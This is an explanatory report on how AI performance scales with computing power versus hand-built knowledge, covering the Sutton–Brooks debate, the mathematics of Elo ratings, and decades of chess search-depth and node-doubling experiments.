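# Returns from computing power and from hand-built knowledge in AI systems

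## How returns are measured, and why the unit decides the shape of the curve

People can improve an artificial intelligence (AI) system by giving it more compute or more human knowledge about its task. Compute is the amount of calculation the system uses, which engineers count in arithmetic operations, positions searched or processor time. A system uses training compute while it learns and inference compute while it answers a question or chooses a move. A chess programmer can add knowledge by writing a rule that gives a small bonus for a rook on an open file, and a medical team can add it by entering the combinations of symptoms that point to a given infection. Researchers have argued for most of the field's history over which input improves systems more.

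A return curve plots performance against the amount of one input while the other inputs are held fixed, as far as possible. Returns are log-linear when each doubling of the input adds the same amount of performance. They are saturating when each doubling adds less than the one before, as performance nears a ceiling. They are stepwise when performance stays nearly flat over a range of the input and then rises abruptly. These definitions measure the input in doublings but don't specify a unit for performance, so a single set of game results from one program can show all three shapes, depending on the unit chosen.

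### What counts as knowledge

People who disagree about "knowledge" in AI often mean different things by it. Hand-built knowledge consists of facts, rules, features or procedures about one domain that people write into a system, like the rook bonus. A general method is an algorithm or architecture that is not specific to one domain. Tree search, which examines moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, works for any game in which players take turns, and the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, handles much besides text. Learned knowledge is what a system extracts from data or from its own play and stores in numerical weights that nobody entered by hand. Two chess programs may both value a queen at about nine pawns, but that value is hand-built knowledge if a programmer entered it and learned knowledge if the program used computing power to derive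 it from a million games against itself.

The computer scientist Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), gave the dispute its best-known form in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argued that AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems, and that this always helps in the short term but in the long run plateaus and even holds back further progress. He wrote that the breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning.

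His reason is that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but the computing power available to a single research project hardly changes, so adding knowledge looks like the only way to get ahead. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing power arrives, and a system full of special rules is poorly suited to using it. Researchers who spend time on one approach also have less for the other. One of his examples is a speech-recognition competition that DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. The winning entrants used hidden Markov models, which are statistical models, and did much more computation.

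In terms of curves, Sutton holds that returns to hand-built knowledge level off, and may turn negative once compute is plentiful, while returns to compute through general methods continue. But the essay contains no measured curve. Its evidence is the histories of chess, Go, speech and vision, where a plateau could mean either that an approach ran out of returns or that researchers stopped working on it.

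Six days later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the human contribution had moved rather than disappeared. His main example was the convolutional neural network, then the standard design for labelling images. Its designers built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks wrote that a network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also chose the architecture and the training regime, and they labelled enormous data sets with what they wanted the system to learn. Brooks wanted to count all the resources these systems use, including human ingenuity and electricity.

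Sutton had also mentioned convolution, as one of the few notions that modern vision systems keep, so he and Brooks agree that it is present but disagree about how much it matters. In 2025 Brooks extended the argument to speech and language in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Before any learning starts, speech systems typically cut the sound into frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, using techniques that engineers had developed to carry intelligible voices over telephone networks. Language models receive text already broken into tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 word pieces for English. In the same essay Brooks conceded that leaving as much as possible to learning was critical in speech and vision, and that it meant throwing out explicit models of phonemes, edges and shading. Those discarded models are hand-built knowledge in the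 sense above, while much of what he defends is closer to a general method or to the preparation of data.

Brooks's warnings about cost were partly right. He expected the slowing of Moore's law and the price of training to make the compute-heavy route unsustainable. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) instead describes companies whose investment in compute has kept growing exponentially. It also describes a handful of firms offering the most powerful systems, which is close to the concentration he feared.

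Language models are hard to classify as relying on either computing power or hand-built knowledge. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that these models are clearly a way of using massive computation and "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". By this report's definitions that knowledge is learned, because nobody wrote it into the program as rules. But it comes from text that people wrote, whereas a game program that learns only by playing against itself uses no human records. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake those that rely on human text.

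If hand-written domain knowledge still improved a system's performance at the largest available compute, that would count against Sutton. Brooks's position is harder to refute because people designed every AI system. We could test it by counting the design work and checking whether it grew or shrank as systems came to rely mainly on compute.

### The Elo scale

Games give the cleanest measurements, because two programs can play each other thousands of times under fixed conditions. The usual scale is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo developed for chess players in the late 1950s. With a win counting 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, a player whose rating exceeds the opponent's by *d* points has an expected score per game of

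$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 10/11, about 91%, whether the two are beginners or masters.

Behind the formula stands the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which assigns each player *i* a positive strength $\gamma_i$ and sets the expected score at that player's share of the combined strength:

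$$E_i = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}.$$

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with an analogy they credit to the philosopher Toby Ord, in which each player holds lottery tickets equal in number to its strength, $\gamma_i$, and a single draw decides the game. The Elo rating is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, $r_i = 400 \log_{10}\gamma_i$ plus a constant, so a player with ten times as many tickets is rated 400 points higher. Player $i$'s chance of beating player $j$ is its share of the tickets, $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$. Dividing the top and bottom by $\gamma_i$ gives $1/(1+\gamma_j/\gamma_i)$, and substituting $\gamma_j/\gamma_i = 10^{-(r_i-r_j)/400}$ gives the Elo formula.

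### One program and five curves

Suppose a program starts 400 Elo points below a fixed opponent and gains 100 points with every doubling of compute. Nothing else about the program changes.

| Doublings | Compute (start = 1) | Elo relative to opponent | Expected score | Strength (opponent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −400 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4 | −200 | 24% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
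| 6 | 64 | +200 | 76% | 3.2 |
| 8 | 256 | +400 | 91% | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | +600 | 97% | 32 |
| 12 | 4,096 | +800 | 99% | 100 |

The results lie on a straight line when Elo is plotted against the number of doublings. Returns are therefore log-linear, and the plot shows no sign of a limit.

The program gains the same number of Elo points with each doubling, but its expected score follows an S-shaped curve. The first doubling adds 6 percentage points, the fourth adds 14 and the twelfth adds less than 1. Measured by expected score, progress appears to accelerate over the first four doublings, hold steady between 24% and 76%, and level off over the last four doublings.

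Measured in Bradley-Terry strength, the same results follow a power law, meaning that multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Neumann and Gros (2022) give the conversion in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. If a program gains *c* Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute *C*, its strength grows as $C^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha = c/400$. A gain of 100 points per doubling is 332 points per tenfold increase, so the exponent is about 0.83, and each doubling of compute multiplies strength by about 1.78. At about 120 Elo per doubling, the exponent reaches 1 and doubling compute doubles strength. On ordinary axes, the strength curve therefore flattens as compute grows for a program gaining 110 points per doubling and steepens for one gaining 130, although their Elo graphs are similar straight lines.

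Plotting compute on an ordinary axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, turns the Elo line into a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. The program gains 800 of its 1,200 points in the first sixteenth of the chart's width, and the last 100 points take up half of it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) criticizes the use of a logarithmic compute axis, as in the chart OpenAI used to present o1, a language model that reasons at length before answering. Accuracy on that chart climbed in a straight line, which looks like healthy progress but means that costs must grow exponentially to keep it going. The essay also notes that test scores of this kind look straight between about 20% and 80% but form an S-curve once the chart covers a wider range. The straight part corresponds to the middle stretch of the table.

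The complaint is right about what a buyer pays today. It is somewhat weaker over a period of years, because when the price of compute halves at regular intervals, a logarithmic compute axis is also roughly a time axis for anyone on a fixed budget. Sutton's argument depends on reading the axis as time.

The curve also becomes a step if the only measure is whether the program wins more than half the games in a 100-game match, assuming no draws. After three doublings, its expected score is 36% and it wins fewer than 1 match in 100. After four, it wins a little under half its matches, and after five, with an expected score of 64%, it wins more than 99%. Anyone who saw only the match results would see almost no progress for three doublings and then a sudden jump. Language models show a related pattern when test scores jump while loss, their average prediction error on text, falls smoothly.

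The best of these five units depends on the purpose. A player who wants to beat one particular opponent cares about the score, and the last four doublings were of almost no use to that player. Someone comparing programs across decades needs a scale with no upper limit, unlike a percentage, which stops at 100. Whether a measure has an upper limit also affects what forecasters can infer from it.

### What an Elo number leaves out

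The Elo scale has no fixed zero, because adding the same constant to everyone's rating changes no prediction. The people who compute ratings therefore have to choose a reference point. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which uses the scale to compare things AI models built, sets the mean rating at 1000. Because reference points can differ, two players rated 2000 on different lists may not be equally strong.

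A rating also depends on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on a chess-playing transformer, rates several models both from games against the chess program Stockfish alone, set to a nominal 2000, and from a Bradley-Terry fit to all 64,746 games in the study. The first method rates the model Player-Base at 1890, and the second rates it at 2006, give or take 10. By the formula, 1890 corresponds to a score of about 35% against Stockfish, while the second method rates the two about equal. Another model, ChessGPT-base, falls from 1731 to 1619. Both differences are bigger than the rating change from a doubling in the worked example.

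The cause is the assumption that one number describes a player. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) explains that under this assumption, odds must multiply along a chain, so if A is a 10-to-1 favourite over B, and B over C, then A must be a 100-to-1 favourite over C. Real programs break this rule because they have particular weaknesses that particular opponents exploit. Long rating scales depend heavily on the rule, because a gap of 1,200 points predicts about one point for the weaker side in a thousand games, and testers usually have to measure such a gap through players in between. The shape of the formula at the extremes is also a modelling choice. *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023) recounts that Elo originally assumed a player's performance follows a normal distribution, while most modern systems use the Bradley-Terry form. The two differ most for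 very lopsided pairings.

An Elo curve can also flatten because programs are approaching perfect play, which they can't exceed. Neumann and Gros found a straight line in Connect Four until their programs came within ten points of a perfect player. The game's limit caused that flattening, so the flattening isn't evidence of diminishing returns to the method.

### Why knowledge is harder to plot

Compute is fairly easy to plot on a horizontal axis because one operation is roughly as useful as another. Hand-built knowledge has no such unit. A count of rules gives "a queen is worth nine pawns" the same weight as a rule about one rare rook ending. A count of features, the properties such as king safety that a chess program adds up when it scores a position, has the same problem. Person-years are a reasonable measure of effort, but they include months spent on failed ideas, so they are a poor measure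 of what ended up in the program. A count of accepted code changes leaves out failed attempts. If a project accepts only changes that pass a playing test, the plot will show strength rising with almost every change, even though the number of rejected attempts may well grow as the program gets harder to improve.

Even with a good unit, the curve would depend on the order in which people add their ideas. In an invented chess example, one feature adds 60 Elo alone and another adds 50, but together they add only 80 because they partly detect the same thing. A team that starts with the first feature records gains of 60 and then 20, while a team that starts with the second records 50 and then 30, even though they end up with identical programs. Programmers also tend to try the most promising ideas first, which makes the curve level off whatever the domain. And if one feature does nothing until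 another is in place, the curve stays flat and then jumps.

Economists meet the same difficulty when they try to estimate returns to research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) reviews the methods and applies them to several kinds of software. The return is, roughly, the growth rate of the software's efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research input, so 1 means the two grow in proportion. Chess has the best data, from Stockfish, and the estimate there is 0.825. (The resemblance to the exponent of 0.83 above is a coincidence; that one concerns compute.) Elsewhere the 90% intervals are wide: 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision, and 0.2 to 3.1 for linear programming, a standard type of optimisation problem. Both intervals include 1, so we can't tell whether efficiency grows more slowly or faster than research input. Even for chess, the paper calls its evidence that research input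 influenced progress weak, because it could not correct for the possibility that progress may also attract research effort.

One way to measure knowledge without a unit of its own is to convert it into an equivalent amount of compute. Forethought distinguishes several ways in which a better system can change a compute curve. The curve can move left, so that the same performance takes a constant factor less compute, or it can become steeper, or it can level off at a higher ceiling. In the worked example, a feature that added 50 Elo at every level of compute would move the curve left by half a doubling, which makes it worth about 1.4 times the hardware. A single figure like this is enough only if the gain is the same at every level. A rule that warns of a threat two moves ahead helps a program that searches one move deep but may add nothing to one that searches ten, so its value in compute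 has to be reported with the amount of compute at which it was measured.

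## Chess: what deeper search buys

Chess has the longest series of measurements of the returns from compute. Since 1982, experimenters have played a program against a copy of itself that searches a little deeper or longer, so the players differ only in compute. For about fifteen years the gains looked log-linear. Larger experiments then found that the gains shrink as search deepens. It is harder to tell how much of the shrinkage comes from search itself and how much from the high share of draws in chess.

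### How a chess program searches

A chess program chooses its move by searching the tree of possible moves and replies to a set depth, measured in plies. One ply is one move by one side. The program uses an evaluation function to score the position at the end of each line of play, then works backwards from these scores, choosing the highest available score on its own turns and assuming the opponent will choose the lowest on theirs.

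A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a plain search examines 35 positions (nodes) at one ply, about 1,200 at two and nearly 2 billion at six. Programs avoid most of this work through alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level, and the first reply it examines to another move wins the program's queen. It can reject that second move without examining the other replies. When the program tries good moves first, pruning cuts the multiplier per ply to roughly the square root of 35, or about 6.

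Later programs search unpromising lines less deeply and extend forcing ones. They also store the positions they have visited. Stockfish's stored data include the evaluation, the best move and earlier search bounds, according to the documentation of *706.stockfish_r*, a SPEC processor benchmark built on Stockfish. These techniques greatly reduce the number of nodes searched. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the Stockfish project, reports that Stockfish 17 needed about 630,000 nodes to reach depth 20 from the starting position and 6.3 million to reach depth 30, or only about 1.26 times as many per ply. Stockfish 9 needed 208 million nodes for depth 30. A ply therefore takes different amounts of compute in different programs, and modern programs do not search every line to the stated depth.

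### The early self-play experiments

Ken Thompson ran the first self-play test of search depth with Belle, then the computer world champion. Each version played 20 games against the version searching one ply less, and each extra ply added 246 Elo on average. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects the results of this experiment and the six that followed.

| Year | Program | Experimenters | Range | Average gain in Elo | Games (per match) |
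|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | Thompson | 3–8 plies | 246 per ply | 100 (20) |
| 1983 | Belle | Condon, Thompson | 4–9 plies | 217 per ply | 300 (20) |
| 1988 | TechMate | Szabo, Szabo | varying time | 156 per doubling | 6,882 (32 to 1,367) |
| 1990 | Hitech | Berliner and colleagues | 4–9 plies | 195 per ply | 1,056 with Lotech (16) |
| 1990 | Lotech, Hitech with less knowledge | Berliner and colleagues | 4–9 plies | 232 per ply | as above |
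| 1994 | Zugzwang | Mysliwietz | nine doublings of speed | 109 per doubling | 450 (50) |
| 1996 | Phoenix | Schaeffer | 3–9 plies | 228 per ply | 120 (20) |
| 1997 | The Turk | Junghanns and colleagues | 3–9 plies | 200 per ply | 480 (80) |

Condon and Thompson assumed that each ply multiplied Belle's work by 5.5, which is about 2.5 doublings. A gain of 246 Elo per ply is therefore about 100 Elo per doubling, close to the Zugzwang figure.

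Almost everybody expected the gains to taper off at some depth, but the experiments did not consistently show this. The second Belle experiment and the Hitech experiment gave weak evidence of smaller gains from six plies onwards. TechMate's gains seemed to shrink a little at long thinking times, where the Szabos had played few games. Phoenix's gains dipped only in its last match, 9 plies against 8. Zugzwang's gains did not decline over nine doublings, and The Turk's scores rose from six plies onwards.

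### Heinz's objection

Ernst Heinz, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that nobody could read a shape off these curves because the matches were too short. (Mysliwietz had made the same criticism in 1994.) If a player scores a share *w* of the points in *n* games, the standard error of that share is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}},$$

and the player's true expected score lies within $w \pm 1.96\,s$ with 95% confidence. In Thompson's first experiment, the 5-ply Belle took 14½ points out of 20 from the 4-ply Belle, a score of 72.5%. The standard error is 10 percentage points, so the true score could be anywhere from 53% to 92%, and the gain from that ply anywhere from about 20 to about 425 Elo. A line through several points like that could be straight, flattening or steepening. With 1,000 games, the same score would narrow the range to roughly 145 to 194 Elo, and Heinz put the minimum for detecting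 diminishing returns at about 1,000 games per match.

He also complained that "fixed depth" could mean either a strictly uniform search or a nominal limit with the program's pruning and extensions left on, and that the published accounts often left unclear which was meant. Nobody else could repeat the experiments, he added, because all the programs were proprietary and several needed special hardware.

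Heinz's own experiment used Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, to play 17,150 games. Of these, 2,500 were a calibration match between two identical 8-ply versions, in which White scored 51.4%, close enough to even to show that the openings were fair. In each of the other seven matches, one version searched one ply deeper than the other. Nominal depths ranged from 5 to 12, and Fritz's normal pruning was left on. The two sides swapped colours after each opening.

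| Depths | Games | Deeper side won | Drawn | Deeper side lost | Score | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 71.5% | 159 |
| 7 v 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 72.5% | 169 |
| 8 v 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 68.8% | 137 |
| 9 v 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 66.4% | 118 |
| 10 v 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 65.6% | 112 |
| 11 v 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 64.1% | 101 |
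| 12 v 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 61.9% | 84 |

The gain from each extra ply halved between 7 and 12 plies. The deeper version's losses stayed at about 11% of games, but it won fewer games and drew more as depth increased.

Heinz could conclude with 95% confidence that the gain was not constant over the whole range, because every match from 9 v 8 plies upwards showed a smaller gain than the two shallowest matches. He could not give the rate of decline with the same confidence. His test did not rule out a gain that was constant up to 8 plies and then constant at a lower level, although he thought this highly unlikely.

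Heinz's test was stricter than necessary because its formula treats two draws as one win and one loss. This exaggerates the scatter when half the games are drawn, since a draw always yields exactly half a point. If draws are counted as draws and the games are assumed to be independent, the standard error of the 12 v 11 match falls from 1.5 to 1.0 percentage points. The drop from 72.5% to 68.8% between the second and third matches is then more than four standard errors, and the drop from 66.4% to 61.9% between 9 v 8 and 12 v 11 is nearly four. The data are therefore also evidence against constant gains within each half of the range. However, they come from a single program, and Heinz wanted others tested in case the result was peculiar to Fritz.

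The Chessprogramming Wiki's *Depth* records the view of Ed Schröder, who wrote the program Rebel, that a test of diminishing returns should compare 6 v 5 plies with 12 v 10, since both give the deeper side a 20% advantage in depth. If Heinz's last two gains add, 12 plies would beat 10 by about 185 Elo, more than the 159 for 6 over 5, and the diminishing returns disappear. But if each ply multiplies the work by a similar factor, going from 10 to 12 plies multiplies the work by that factor twice, so comparing one ply at a time is fairer for anyone who pays for compute.

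### Did errors hide the effect?

Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues had already proposed a reason why the early curves looked straight in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (1997). In Othello and checkers, extra plies brought shrinking benefits, while in chess a program searching one ply deeper kept scoring about 80%. They claimed that returns diminish in chess too, but that programs make so many errors at depths up to 9 plies that match results hide it. Part of their explanation was that self-play games are unusually long. Junghanns and Schaeffer also called the linear chess results misleading in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (1997).

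An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose an extra ply prevents a serious error on one move in 12 at a shallow depth, and on one move in 24 at a greater depth. The benefit per move halves, but over a 60-move game the chance of preventing at least one such error falls only from over 99% to 92%. If one serious error usually decides the game, the match score hardly changes.

Their evidence came mostly from measures other than match results, including a count of how often Phoenix and The Turk changed their chosen move in about 1,000 positions. Heinz praised the attempt but doubted that the claims would survive rigorous statistical and methodological testing. His own results fit the claim about errors fairly well, since a strong program's curve bent once the search was deep enough, but they don't confirm it because he did not measure error rates. Game length explains little of the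 bend in Fritz's curve, because the average game lasted between 63 and 68 moves at every depth.

### How often the chosen move changes

Self-play at great depth is slow, so researchers also used a faster method, the "go deep" experiment. A program searches a fixed set of positions to increasing depths, and the experimenter counts how often each new ply changes the move it rates best. Monty Newborn proposed in 1985 that such changes are usually improvements, so their frequency could be used to estimate the gain in strength. His counts for Belle, from 447 positions searched to 11 plies, closely matched Thompson's self-play results.

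In 1997 Robert Hyatt and Newborn had Hyatt's program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. From 9 plies onwards, each extra ply changed the program's best move in about 15% to 17% of positions. Heinz (1998) repeated the experiment with his own program, DarkThought, and found that the rate averaged 16% between 11 and 14 plies, though it fell to 13.7% at the last ply. Between 30% and 50% of the new moves were ones the program had not rated best at any shallower depth. When Heinz later searched to 16 plies, the rate was still roughly 15%.

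Heinz's objection to the self-play experiments applies here too. With 347 positions, a rate of 16% has a 95% margin of about 4 percentage points either way, so a slow decline from 18% to 14% would have been hard to tell from no decline. Steenhuisen (2005) ran Crafty on many more positions, searching 4,500 from the opening phase to 18 plies and others to as many as 20. He found that the chance of a new best move falls exponentially with depth, and faster in positions nearer the end of the game.

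The rate at which deeper search finds a new best move also varies widely between programs and positions. In *The law of diminishing returns*, posted to a chess-programming forum, Schröder (2002) reported Rebel's own running statistics, in which the rate was below 2% from 16 plies on. DarkThought's rate was 15% at the same nominal depth. Guid and Bratko (2007) ran Crafty, Rybka and Shredder on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that the decline in the rate with depth depended on how far one side was ahead and on the quality of the program's evaluation function, and to some extent on the phase of the game and the material left on the board.

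Go-deep experiments count how often a chess program changes its choice of move when it searches deeper. The changes become less frequent as depth increases, but they continue. The counts don't measure how many games these changes decide, because a switch between two moves that both draw easily counts as much as a switch that saves a lost game. Larger samples don't fix this problem.

### Doubling the nodes

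More recent experiments have mostly doubled the number of nodes or the thinking time rather than adding plies, which makes different programs easier to compare. The most detailed series is in Laskos's *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, a post on the chess forum TalkChess. It reports 13 matches in which Houdini 3 played itself, with one side given twice as many nodes per move as the other. Every second match is shown here.

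| Nodes per move | Games | Drawn | Wins per loss | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 v 2,000 | 5,000 | 16% | 11.0 | 303 |
| 16,000 v 8,000 | 5,000 | 23% | 7.8 | 237 |
| 64,000 v 32,000 | 4,997 | 33% | 5.8 | 179 |
| 256,000 v 128,000 | 1,998 | 43% | 4.7 | 136 |
| 1.0 million v 512,000 | 1,999 | 51% | 4.8 | 115 |
| 4.1 million v 2.0 million | 999 | 61% | 3.6 | 79 |
| 16.4 million v 8.2 million | 1,000 | 67% | 3.9 | 68 |

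The table omits a match between its first two rows, in which searching 8,000 nodes instead of 4,000 gained 280 Elo. Doubling the search at four million nodes therefore gained little more than a quarter as much Elo as doubling it at a few thousand. In *Doubling of time control*, another TalkChess thread, Komodo 9.3 also gained less from each successive doubling of thinking time: 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 Elo.

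Stockfish 8's gains from deeper search shrank sooner than Houdini's. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 post, started at 17.5 million nodes per move and halved the number twelve times. The first four halvings lowered Stockfish's rating by an average of 24 Elo each, the middle four by 101 and the last four by 225. Houdini gained about 80 Elo per doubling over roughly the same range as Stockfish's first four halvings. The comparison is rough. The first Stockfish match had only 100 games, so by Heinz's formula its result of 14 Elo has a margin of error of nearly 70 either way. The sample command in the post also names no opening book, so the games may all have begun from the normal starting position, which would produce many draws.

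The newest comparable test is also the most useful, because it varies the openings. *Useful data* reports matches between Stockfish 17, whose time was fixed, and Stockfish 14, which got the same amount, then four, six and eight times as much. The testers used both ordinary three-move openings and openings that favour one side, with each engine playing each opening once as White and once as Black.

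The ordinary Elo scale counts every game. The project also reports "normalized game pair Elo", which is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of game pairs won to pairs lost, with a 2–0 result counting double. Pairs that end 1–1 don't affect the ratio. The table shows Stockfish 14's total improvement against its opponent from eight times the thinking time (three doublings). The two scales use different multipliers, so figures can be compared within a column but not between columns.

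| Time for the whole game (plus increment per move) | Openings | Improvement, ordinary Elo | Improvement, game-pair Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (+0.1) | favouring one side | 183 | 202 |
| 10 seconds (+0.1) | ordinary | 123 | 193 |
| 60 seconds (+0.6) | favouring one side | 118 | 171 |
| 60 seconds (+0.6) | ordinary | 64 | 157 |

With ordinary openings, increasing the base time sixfold halves the gain from the extra compute when measured in ordinary Elo, but reduces it by less than a fifth on the game-pair scale.

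### Three causes of flattening

**Draws** set an arithmetical limit on Elo. If a share *D* of the games is drawn, the stronger side can do no better than win all the rest, which gives it a score of $1 - D/2$. Its measured advantage therefore cannot exceed

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{2-D}{D}.$$

Even if a program never loses, its measured Elo lead can be at most 191 when half the games are drawn, 70 when 80% are drawn and 35 when 90% are drawn. An older Stockfish test came close to this kind of limit. With eight times the thinking time, Stockfish won 561 games against the same program with normal thinking time, drew 434 and lost 5. It gained 218 Elo, and the maximum at that draw rate was 223.

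In fastgm's *Elo gain by core doubling*, draws also limited how much Komodo 14 gained from more processor threads. Over successive doublings, draws rose from 68% to 84% and the gain per doubling fell from 78 Elo to 4. Draws don't explain all of that drop, because the last doubling, from 64 to 128 threads, added no processor cores. Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the chance of a draw at nearly 100% when the program plays itself from a position it rates as exactly level.

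Draws explain most of the flattening at high node counts but much less of it at low ones. Between 256,000 and 16.4 million nodes, Houdini's gain per doubling halved, while its wins per loss fell only from 4.7 to 3.9. Laskos also thought this ratio was nearly constant in longer games. Below 256,000 nodes, the ratio fell from 11.0 to 4.7, so the extra nodes did add less strength there. Fritz falls between these two cases, since its gain per ply halved as its wins per loss fell from 5.6 to 3.0.

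One poster in the Komodo 9.3 thread called this a fundamental flaw in the Elo model, because the program plays better chess with an hour than with a second, yet its rating barely rises. The complaint is fair if the rating is meant to measure the quality of moves. It matters less to someone who wants to win games from the usual starting position, because those games really do end in draws.

Returns from deeper search also shrink as programs approach perfect play, which flattened Neumann and Gros's curve for Connect Four. This cause is separate from draws, though in chess near-perfect play also produces draws. The decline in Steenhuisen's counts fits this explanation, as does another Stockfish measurement, which used openings that favour one side. A 20% time advantage added 38 Elo for Stockfish 7 but only about 25 for the much stronger Stockfish 15.

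Nobody knows how far away perfect play is, and extrapolations from the curves disagree widely. Laskos fitted a formula to his Houdini data, added up the predicted gains from infinitely many doublings, and put a perfect player at about 4,810 on a rating list where Houdini stood at 3,170. Another forum member summed a simpler formula that Laskos had proposed for the same data and got about 4,550. Marcel, in *Elo Increase per Doubling*, quotes a third estimate of 4,210, which its author offered only "for fun", noting that one number does not capture chess skill. Later, in *Doubling of time control*, Laskos expected Komodo's gains in self-play to vanish at 3,700 to 3,800, with every game drawn. That limit applies to one program playing itself and can lie well below perfect play.

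Real programs level off before they reach perfect play. Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]*, reported that a network of Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned from self-play, gained only 1 to 7 Elo per doubling above 400,000 nodes. Stockfish 8 gained little from doublings at millions of nodes, yet in fast games Stockfish 15 was more than 500 Elo stronger. A program with a better evaluation function can keep improving at search depths where an older one has stalled, so a flat curve may reflect the program's weaknesses more than the limits of chess.

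**Tuning for a given speed** is the least documented cause. Developers cannot play thousands of long games after every code change, so they test changes in very fast games and keep the ones that win. In the comments on *A closer look at chess scalings*, the post's author estimated that these tests run at a few million nodes per move. He thought that long competition games give developers a reason to tune for larger searches, and that nobody optimises for much smaller ones. Such settings could waste compute at other speeds, which would make a curve flatten beyond the tested range for reasons that have little to do with chess. He offered this as an outsider's understanding and suggested asking a Stockfish developer.

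Some evidence shows that a program's design affects how well it uses extra time. In ten-second games, Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much time as Stockfish 17 to play at the same strength. In sixty-second games the project puts the factor at 16, which must be an extrapolation, since Stockfish 17 was still ahead at the largest handicap in the published data, a factor of 8. The newer program's advantage in compute grows with the length of the game, but better evaluation could produce that as easily as better tuning. None of these experiments separated the two, which would require tuning one copy of an engine in ten-second games and another in ten-minute games, leaving the evaluation unchanged, and plotting both over the same range of nodes.

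## Chess, checkers and Othello: hand-written knowledge against search

The depth experiments kept a program's evaluation function fixed and varied how deeply it searched. In a smaller group of experiments, researchers instead added knowledge to a program or removed it, then compared the game results. They found one large gain, from a very simple piece of knowledge. Further gains were too small to measure reliably in the few games they played. Researchers still haven't settled whether knowledge loses its value as search deepens.

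### What a richer evaluation function costs

The simplest useful evaluation function for chess adds up the values of the pieces, with perhaps nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. A programmer can add terms for exposed kings, weak pawns or control of the centre. A good term makes the score more accurate, but computing it for every position scored takes time, so the program examines fewer positions per move and searches less deeply.

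If a richer function makes each node *k* times as slow, and each extra ply multiplies the number of nodes by *b*, the program loses

$$\frac{\log k}{\log b}$$

plies of depth. With Belle's multiplier of 5.5, doubling the time per node costs 0.41 plies, or about 100 Elo. A term that slows the program by 10% costs about 14 Elo, so it has to earn more than that at equal depth to be worth including.

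Knowledge that slows the search sacrifices less playing strength as computers get faster. In the Houdini 3 matches, halving the number of nodes searched lowered Elo far less at millions of nodes per move than at a few thousand. A slow piece of knowledge that a programmer rightly removed in 1985 might therefore be worth restoring on a modern machine, provided its benefit has not shrunk just as fast.

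The need for speed also limited how programmers could represent knowledge. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who worked on the chess program Phoenix and the checkers program Chinook, wrote in *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991) that no competitive chess program used AI languages or AI methods of representing knowledge, because they were too slow. Chess programmers instead wrote their knowledge as short numerical calculations.

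### The curve of equal strength

The trade-off between search and knowledge can be drawn on a chart, with search on the horizontal axis and knowledge on the vertical axis. Each curve on the chart joins the combinations that play equally well. It runs from the upper left, where programs have a lot of built-in knowledge and search little, to the lower right, where they have little knowledge and search a lot. Curves farther from the origin represent stronger play.

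Junghanns and Schaeffer describe two extremes, perfect knowledge and exhaustive search. A program that knew the true value of every position could choose its move by comparing the positions one move ahead, with no deeper search. If it could instead follow every line to the end of the game, it would need to know only the rules. Neither is feasible for an interesting game.

Some small parts of games can be played from knowledge with almost no search. *Computer Chess and Search* describes a machine that the Spanish engineer Torres y Quevedo designed around 1890 to play the ending of king and rook against king. It followed fixed rules and did not search. Endgame databases also make search unnecessary, and they cover far more positions. A computer works backwards from finished games and stores the result of every position with, for example, six pieces or fewer, so that a program can look up the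 answer. This knowledge is perfect, but it comes from computation done in advance rather than from rules written by hand.

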